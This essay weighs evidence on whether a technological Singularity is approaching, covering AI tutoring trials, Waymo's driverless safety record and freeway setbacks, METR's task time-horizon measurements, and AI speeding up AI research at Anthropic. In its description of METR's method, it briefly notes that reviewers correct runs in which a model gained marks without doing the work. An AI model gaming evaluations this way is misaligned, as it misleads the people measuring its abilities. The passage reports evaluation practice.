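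The broader of the two studies, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,200 students in 55 real university classes, mainly in applied science, statistics and business. Lecturers designed their own AI tools, such as tutors that asked questions before giving answers, or simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers then randomly chose which classes would start using the tools at once and which would wait a term, and compared each class's exam results with its results in earlier years.

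Scores on supervised exams, where students could not use AI, rose by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers analysed individual students and by 0.26 when they analysed whole classes. Either gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile or slightly higher. The exam analysis covered 4,768 students in 44 class-terms, but its margin of error was wide enough that the true effect could be close to zero or above half a standard deviation. The researchers excluded ten class-terms where students could have used AI in exams. They had not registered this sensible rule in advance. They found no change in engagement or satisfaction.

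The StudentBench trial compared AI tutors with human tutors. Northcutt and colleagues gave 2,383 people two practice tests for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate study. Between the tests, some had an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, some had an hour with an expert human on a video call, and a control group watched unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by 6 percentage points more than the videos did, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. Human tutors raised scores by an average of 0.6 points more than AI tutors, a difference small enough to count as equivalent by the study's standard. The result did not establish equivalence for the verbal section alone. The cheapest AI tutor cost about seven cents a session, compared with $75 for a human.

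The study was funded by a company, Handshake AI, and measured gains only on the day. It had no group that practised alone, so some of the gain may come from doing more questions. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found the same gap across the research in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*: AI tutors can improve learning under the right conditions, but there is much less evidence that students retain it or can apply it elsewhere. The tutor's design also matters. Northcutt and colleagues cite an experiment in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help improved students' performance during practice but made it worse once the help was removed.

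The two trials make the argument from trained minds more plausible in one respect, because they suggest that good individual teaching can become very cheap. They do not address the main weakness of MOOCs, because neither shows that a person studying alone and for free would keep going for months. Northcutt and colleagues paid their participants and excluded unfinished sessions, while the students of Li and colleagues were enrolled at universities.

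The trials also weaken the argument from learners' records. The AI tutors in StudentBench matched expert humans, although they were general-purpose language models running on two simple prompts and Northcutt and colleagues did not train them on any platform's logs. Coursera's data may help improve a tutor, but most of the teaching ability evidently came from progress in language models. If tutors keep getting better for that reason, they are evidence about machine intelligence, and the feedback test must be applied to how developers improve the models.

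Northcutt and colleagues tested only the first of their three conditions for recursive human self-improvement, that the technology improves people's abilities. It is unclear whether someone who gains two marks on a GRE test then uses an AI tutor better, or whether the next hour of tutoring brings as large a gain. The same uncertainty applies to the "teaching explosion" put to Chalmers as a parody. Even with better tutoring, every new human student has to start from the beginning, whereas developers who have trained an AI system to do research well can run thousands of copies of it at once.

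## Autonomous vehicles

Engineers can copy a software improvement to every autonomous vehicle in a fleet, whereas university students each have to learn the material themselves. This makes a feedback loop plausible. Cars record unusual situations on the road, engineers use the recordings to train better software, and better software lets the operator deploy more cars. The loop would contribute to a Singularity only if it also sped up AI research.

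People draw opposite lessons from autonomous vehicles. Some conclude that machines now act safely in an open physical world, among unpredictable people. Others note that this took about twenty years after the first convincing demonstrations, which suggests that machines are slow to become competent in the physical world. Both could be right, and how much we can infer about AI in general from the delay depends on its causes.

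### How a driverless car works

A robotaxi repeats three steps many times a second:

1. It perceives. Cameras pick up signs and signals, radar measures how fast things are moving, and lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Neural networks turn these signals into a list of nearby objects, with a type, position and speed for each.
2. It predicts. For each moving object, the software estimates several paths the object might take over the next few seconds, and how likely each one is. A cyclist coming up behind a parked lorry will probably swing out around it but might stop.
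3. It plans. The software compares many possible paths for the car itself, scores them for safety, legality and progress, and sends the best one to the steering, brakes and motor.

Some developers train a single network to do all three, but the hard part is still the very long list of situations that are individually rare. Ordinary traffic supplies plenty of examples of everything else. A car that can handle everything except situations that come up once in 10,000 miles will probably look perfect in a week of demonstrations. Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the leading American service, drives more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). A fleet driving that far would meet more than 400 such situations every week.

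Some of these failures come from gaps in what the developers modelled. Hack Education recounts that when Uber began offering rides in test cars in San Francisco in 2016, the cars could turn right through a bicycle lane because the company had no adequate model of bicycle lanes. Closed roads are a subtler problem, because software can detect every traffic cone and still not recognise that a crew has closed the lane. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco, who says that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the roadway but that often "it can't understand context".

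During the 2012 ride in Google's car, a passenger asked Sebastian Thrun what would happen if a tree fell across the road. Thrun said the car would stop and the person at the wheel would take over. That was a reasonable answer for a test car, but a car with nobody at the wheel also has to work out what to do after it stops.

### The forecasts and the record

In March 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held a 142-mile race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Thrun's Stanford team won. In November 2007 six vehicles completed a course through the streets of a disused air base, driving among other traffic and under California's driving rules.

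The best distance had grown about eighteenfold in 19 months, doubling every four and a half months. Google started its own project in 2009, and confident forecasts followed.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years | Some Phoenix residents rode with safety drivers from 2017, and the public could ride without one from October 2020 |
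| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | Ford would have cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Argo AI, the developer Ford backed, closed in October 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides would be in autonomous vehicles within five years | Almost none were in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive |
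| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020 | Tesla's first robotaxi service opened in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Brin's prediction was the closest, and he led the project that eventually worked. The others missed by wide margins. In 2017 the head of Otto, Uber's self-driving truck company, predicted that the technology would reshape trucking within ten years, and that period is nearly over. According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), the truck developer Aurora now plans to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on US highways by 2030. Reaching that target would require a very steep increase in four years.

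Forecasters often misjudged which parts would be hard. Freeways have no pedestrians or traffic lights, and Google's team had been working toward driving on them since 2009, but Waymo first offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

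Extrapolation has also failed more recently. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that Waymo's weekly rides had grown 25-fold in two years and predicted that, at that rate, they would more than likely reach a million by early 2026. In February, Waymo was giving about 400,000 a week. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* gives an earlier figure, for May 2024, and Sataua (2026) gives the company's latest in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

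| Date | Paid rides a week | Doubling time since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 5 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 5 months |
| February 2026 | Over 400,000 | About 15 months |
| November 2026 | Over 500,000 | At least 15 months |

The lengthening doubling times look like the middle of an S-curve, though the number of rides also depends on permits, customers and how many cars Waymo can buy. The two doubling times observed by April 2025 were nearly identical, but it would have been wrong to expect the next one to match them.

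### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Much of the delay comes from the difficulty of proving that serious failures are rare. Suppose a car has crashes of some kind at an average rate of *R* per mile, at random. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is:

P(no crashes) = e^(−Rn)

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *R*, the car must drive so far without a crash that a car with rate *R* would have managed it only 5% of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving gives:

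n = ln(20) / R ≈ 3 / R

An autonomous car needs to drive about three times the average distance between human drivers' crashes without a failure. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes and 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. The US average is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

| What the car must avoid | Failure-free miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
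|---|---|---|
| Any injury crash | 0.8 million | A day and a half |
| A serious injury or death | 14 million | Three and a half weeks |
| A death | 250 million | 14 months |

A developer with 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than eleven years to cover the distance in the last row. These are minimum figures. A single fatal crash, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement from about 250 million miles to about 395 million. The calculation is also valid only if the car stays the same, and developers keep changing the software.

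Developers therefore also test in simulation, where they can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone. Simulation works well for known dangers, but a simulator can include a situation only after somebody has thought of it or recorded it on the road.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in about 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,020 expected for comparable human drivers over the same distance. They were in about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the 58 expected. Even allowing for chance, three crashes imply that the true rate of these serious crashes is at most about a seventh of the human rate.

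Waymo's crash data come from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The data for human drivers come from police records for the same areas and cover only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the places where its cars drive most. It counts every crash involving its cars, regardless of fault.

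Waymo also has to correct for injury crashes that people never report to the police, about 32% of the total by a national estimate. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The figure for serious injuries uses no correction, so it does not have this weakness.

Other objections are that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that many of the drivers have older cars. The benchmark fairly represents the traffic that Waymo might replace, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than recent-model cars with human drivers, which partly answers the objection about older cars.

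The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently checked about 50 million miles of Waymo driving from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that Waymo did worse than people in only one of the four cities, Austin. Waymo's own later data from 21 million miles in Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. The studies count different kinds of crashes, so their percentages should not be expected to match, but both find a large overall advantage for Waymo.

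There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on ordinary city streets. It is still unclear whether they have fewer fatal crashes, because Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to tell, or whether they are safer on freeways, which the comparison leaves out.

### The freeway ban and later setbacks

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways nationwide, though it continued freeway testing with specialists at the wheel. It said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

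Waymo had already tried to fix this. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company left the freeways in May after similar incursions, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned in July. An operator can correct its whole fleet at once, but this correction evidently did not cover enough of the ways a road can be closed.

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company had already updated its software for the first, which concerned officers directing traffic by hand. It was still working on a remedy for the second, which concerned closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. NHTSA was also investigating incidents in which Waymo cars passed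 stopped school buses, most of which happened after the company said it had fixed the problem.

*Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that several cars also stalled in heavy rain in San Francisco that month and that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on November 23 before further storms. The business still grew, and by December 2 Waymo had opened its service to teenagers in six more cities.

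Tesla is expanding quickly from a much smaller base. KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Tesla's registered autonomous vehicles in Texas rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November. Tesla says on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries. By the calculation above, it would need about 800,000 driverless miles without an injury crash, including crashes caused by other people, as Waymo counts them, to show that its injury-crash rate is lower than that of human drivers in Waymo's cities.

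### Machines that call for help

In *Multiplicity has More Potential Than Singularity*, Ken Goldberg, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, offered "multiplicity" as an alternative to the Singularity, using the term for systems in which diverse groups of people and machines solve problems together. In one version, many people demonstrate a task, software combines their demonstrations into a policy, and the machine monitors its confidence and alerts a human when it drops. Goldberg said this approach was important in Google's self-driving cars, and he expected human input to keep a "vital ongoing role" in AI.

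Waymo's remote assistance follows the same pattern. When the software cannot resolve a situation, it sends a question to a human agent, who sees the scene and offers advice that the software can use or reject. The agent does not drive the car remotely. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Human Progress contrasts this with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule.

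In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies it questioned refused to say how often their cars request help. Waymo's staffing figures do limit how much help its cars could receive, though. Seventy agents working every minute of the week could spend an average of about 1.8 minutes on each of 400,000 rides. The software must therefore do nearly all the driving, though people also maintain the cars and rescue those that get stuck.

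A few minutes of remote advice can still determine what a car does. The National Transportation Safety Board found that one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Tesla's remote staff can even drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour.

The arrangement has a more general weakness when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a fire at a San Francisco substation cut power to traffic lights across much of the city. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that many cars stopped and the support team could not keep up. Thrun's answer to the fallen tree was for the car to stop, but during the outage stopping became a hazard. Waymo's cars made nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day, and one of them delayed an ambulance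 for 40 minutes.

Goldberg was right about how such systems would develop, and the blackout shows that people are still necessary. He gave less attention to how small the human share might become. One agent for 43 cars is a very different partnership from one driver for each car, and companies have a strong financial reason to reduce the human share further. The software also calls for help only when it detects its own uncertainty, so this safeguard offers no protection when it confidently classifies a closed lane as open.

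### How fast driving is improving

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR compared progress in driving with progress in other domains. It used time horizons, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system completes half the time. METR estimated that time horizons double about every 20 months in driving and about every four months in software tasks. At those rates, they would grow eightfold in driving over five years and about 33,000-fold in software.

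The driving figure comes from Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which requires constant supervision despite its name, so a car using it is not autonomous. METR used owners' records of the distance between disengagements, which occur when the human takes over or the system hands back control. It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It then multiplied the average time by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), because a system that fails at random has a 50% chance of lasting 0.69 times its average. If the average were an hour, the time horizon would be about 42 minutes.

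METR warns that owners may use the system only where they expect it to work, and that Waymo is probably far ahead but does not publish comparable data. A 50% success rate is also far below what passengers would accept from a taxi. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of how good the best autonomous vehicles are, but it suggests that autonomous driving has improved steadily and much more slowly than AI's software work.

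Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at 170 million miles, at 220 million (Waymo, 2026), and at 271 million. These are running totals, which change slowly, but if the injury rate had halved over the last hundred million miles, the figure would have risen to about 85%. The rate may be hard to reduce further, because nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, in which even a careful car can be hit from behind. The cars were also entering new cities, and the Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes vehicles that keep encountering situations they are not prepared for. Keeping the same safety record in harder conditions is an improvement, but it does not resemble the runaway progress of a Singularity.

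### Whether more driving speeds up AI

The feedback loop within driving exists, but it becomes harder to sustain as the software improves. If better software makes a failure half as common, the fleet must drive twice as far to record the same number of examples. A growing fleet can keep pace for a while, but the number of cars cannot double indefinitely. Better driving also does not increase the number of engineers improving the software, which runaway improvement would require.

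Autonomous vehicles could help AI research indirectly through data, money or cheaper transport. Recordings of traffic are valuable for training other robots, but they contain little about how to design a learning algorithm or run an experiment. Waymo reportedly has annual revenue of more than $350 million but no profit, so it does not yet repay the research money it uses. Driverless trucks might make data centres a little cheaper to build, but only as a one-time saving. AI research contributes more to driving than it gets back. For example, EMMA, a driving model that Waymo's researchers published in 2024, is built on Google's general-purpose model Gemini.

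The long delay is also weaker evidence against a runaway than it looks. Autonomous driving took so long partly because each mistake can kill someone and because proving that mistakes are rare takes hundreds of millions of miles. An AI system that does research on other AI systems can fail thousands of times in a computer, using up only some compute, and needs to succeed only occasionally. The delay is more relevant to the parts of a runaway that would depend on the physical world, such as building chip factories and power stations, where errors are expensive and tests take time. So far, more driving has improved the cars and let them operate in more places, but it has not measurably accelerated AI research.

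## Machine intelligence: what the capability trends show

When Ernest Davis (2013) wrote *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence* for the *Ubiquity* symposium, driving was one of the few everyday skills that machines had begun to master. Davis argued that superhuman general intelligence was not imminent because computers were still far behind people on most tasks that people do without effort. He named three obstacles (vision, language understanding and real-world reasoning) and backed each with error rates or sample questions, so readers can check his argument against the models of late 2026.

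### Davis's three obstacles

Davis cited a vision program that named the category of a bird in a photograph, such as duck or owl, with about 40% precision. Another program searched a collection for pictures that matched a phrase. It did well on "horse and rider jumping", but by the time it had found half the pictures of a dog lying on a sofa, more than 95% of its results were wrong. Current models describe such photographs in ordinary sentences, and machine vision is now good enough for driverless taxis.

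Davis illustrated the language problem with Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which one changed word changes what a pronoun means. If someone pours milk from a bottle into a cup until it is full, "it" is the cup, but changing "full" to "empty" makes "it" the bottle. Getting both right requires some knowledge of pouring. By 2019 language models were getting more than 90% of a standard set right, and Davis later joined colleagues in declaring the test defeated.

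Davis considered real-world reasoning the hardest of the three. Wolfram Alpha, a question-answering program, could calculate the distance between Jupiter and Mars on a day in 1604, but not determine whether a lunar eclipse ever comes the day before a solar one. (It never does, because a lunar eclipse needs a full moon and a solar eclipse a new one, about two weeks apart.) No program could work out which is bigger, a bottle or a pitcher, if milk from the bottle made the pitcher overflow. Leading chatbots now answer such questions easily, but Davis's examples have become weak tests because they may have been in a model's training text.

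Some of the harder cases remain open. In 2013 Davis thought that answering questions about a film was not plausible even as a research project. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent co-author of his, used a similar example in May 2026. He argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that good results in coding do not show that a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. Models are also uneven at understanding what people want. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wanted.

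Davis's forecast was more cautious than his examples suggest. He saw little justification for believing that the obstacles would remain after the next couple of decades, and even less for believing that they would be overcome. He wrote that a conceptual breakthrough might change everything, but that more computing power, more data and incremental advances very probably would not. Developers have since removed most of the obstacles with a great deal of computing power and data, plus a few new ideas such as the transformer. Whether that proves him wrong depends on whether those ideas count as a conceptual breakthrough. Either way, the weaknesses he listed are no longer much reason to think that superhuman general intelligence is remote.

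### How METR measures a time horizon

Davis had to describe progress one task at a time, because 40% on birds and 82% on pronouns have no common unit. METR uses human working time as the unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method, which has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can mark automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
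2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
3. The AI system attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it gained the marks without doing the work, and correct the score.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the system's chance of success for each length of task.
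5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *H* is the 50% time horizon and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the bottom of the fraction is 2 and the chance of success is 50%, whatever the value of *k*.

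Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four, which corresponds to a *k* of 1. On that curve, the model would succeed at 20% of 64-hour tasks and reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is a long extrapolation, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, but it shows how much the choice of success rate matters. Marcus objects to the 50% figure for the same reason, arguing that reliability has always been the main problem with such systems.

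The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. The people used for comparison are also new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be, and an experienced employee might need much less time. Even within the tested fields, success is uneven. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

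### From one hour to 27

METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. The table gives some of those results and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
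| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR then ran short of hard enough tasks and added new ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks in November 2026, equivalent to three or four days of someone's work, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so it doubled 4.75 times in 20 months, or once every 4.2 months. That is close to METR's fitted rate, considering that the tasks changed.

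A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times 27. That is 2.6 doublings, which would take about nine and a half months at METR's rate and bring models to month-long tasks in September 2027. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an earlier piece that assumed a doubling every four months, arrived at the end of 2027. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date as follows:

| Assumption | Months from November 2026 | Date |
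|---|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 9.5 | September 2027 |
| The true horizon now is half as long | 13.1 | December 2027 |
| Success rate of 80%, with that horizon a quarter as long | 16.7 | April 2028 |
| Doubling slows to every 7 months | 18.4 | June 2028 |

Because growth is exponential, large errors in the starting point shift the projected date by only months. The calculation depends much more on the assumptions that growth will continue and that a month-long task is simply a longer version of a day-long one. A month of real work usually includes changes of plan, other people, and decisions whose results appear weeks later, which METR's tasks mostly leave out.

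### Unfamiliar games and unsolved problems

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, addresses the worry that models only repeat what they have seen. It places a system in small game-like worlds without instructions, so it must discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every world and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

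Davis described a field in which accuracy levelled off well below the human level and a rise from 60% to 62% took months. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to most of the available marks in eight months. The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores, though, shows that a result can depend heavily on the software around a model.

The mathematical results of 2026 are more impressive still, because no human had solved the problems first:

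- In July, a counterexample found with an AI model showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerned when a transformation built from polynomials can be undone by another of the same kind. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.
- In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof invents a completely new construction.
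- In November, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*.

These results are good evidence that AI can surpass the best humans in at least some demanding intellectual work. They also weaken the idea that language models can only rearrange existing knowledge. But people still chose famous problems for the machines to work on, and at least one mathematician contributed to the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

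### How capability trends mislead

A test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. By May 2026 METR was warning that its time horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, because the best models failed too few of its tasks. Estimating a time horizon requires a good number of successes and failures on either side of it. When there are few failures, one or two tasks can change the estimate a lot.

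The uncertainty ranges in the table show this. The upper end of the range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about three times the lower end, while for Opus 4.6 it is thirteen times. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a thirteenfold range amounts to more than a year of progress. Measurements of human times also get worse for long tasks, since paying experts to spend days on a task is expensive. In January, METR had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Human times in the November set are also mostly estimates, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

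Even the choice of tasks affects the estimates. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

A deeper problem is that AI has progressed fastest where answers are easy to check. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works well when a computer can mark the attempts, as in coding and formal mathematics, which are also the easiest fields to build tests for. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points out that METR's tasks rarely require a system to deal with others, conserve a scarce resource or avoid a serious mistake. He is right that these tasks are an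 unrepresentative sample of work, but he goes too far in concluding that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, since a system that can finish a day's programming is useful even if that ability doesn't generalise.

METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six leading models some of Epoch AI's actual work, and none met the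 standard the institute expects of employees.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between benchmark tasks and real ones. From data that the companies published, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of that gap is expected, because company staff know their own code and so work faster than METR's newcomers, perhaps by as much as tenfold. A constant gap would only delay the point at which models can complete a month's work. Starting from 16 minutes, they would need 9.3 doublings to reach a 167-hour month, which would take 33 months at METR's rate. But Naam also finds that the length of tasks models can complete is growing more slowly for real tasks than for benchmark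 ones, and if that continues, the delay will keep growing. Models are still improving at real tasks, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

Ability is uneven even between fields with checkable answers. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, the earlier GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. But Jaeho Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra trailed on software, 164 to 167. A single curve for "machine intelligence" hides such differences, and the model with the highest overall score may not be the best at the work that matters most for building its successor.

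### Why fast improvement alone does not show a runaway

METR's January data do show doubling times getting shorter, as they would in a runaway. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Epoch AI found a similar speed-up in several measures and dated it to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

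A new training method can raise the growth rate once, after which the rate stays at the new level. This is a simpler explanation than feedback, and the figures since then fit it reasonably well. The doubling time METR reported in November, 3.6 months or about 110 days, is no shorter than the 89 days of January, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. METR also found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did.

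Even a time horizon that became infinite on a definite date would not amount to a Singularity. A system that succeeded at least half the time on every task METR's professionals could finish, however long it took them, would have no finite horizon, because its success rate would never fall below 50% as tasks got longer. Such a system would be extremely useful, but on this measure it could still be no better than a skilled professional who has just joined the project. Because time horizons compare machines with people, they are useful for tracking progress toward human ability but of little use for estimating how far beyond it machines might go.

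The time horizons also don't show why they are rising. They could double just as regularly whether human researchers were using ever more money and compute or AI systems were supplying more and more of the ideas. Telling the two apart requires evidence about who does the research and how much AI speeds it up.

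## Machine intelligence: whether AI is speeding up AI research

The fullest evidence on who does AI research and how much AI speeds it up comes from inside Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR staff reviewed the company's internal records and interviewed its researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the current speed-up probably came from its own use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports these findings but omits much of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public.

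### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. The records covered test scores, training compute, staff numbers and how employees used AI.

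They also covered models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw their scores but neither asked for nor received a chance to try them. Anthropic's staff can use a new model in their research well before outsiders can, so public releases are a late and incomplete guide to the pace of research.

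### The doubled rate of progress

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

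That interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of test questions varies. When METR changed such choices, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR's overall judgment of "around twice" also drew on evidence it could not publish. The team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

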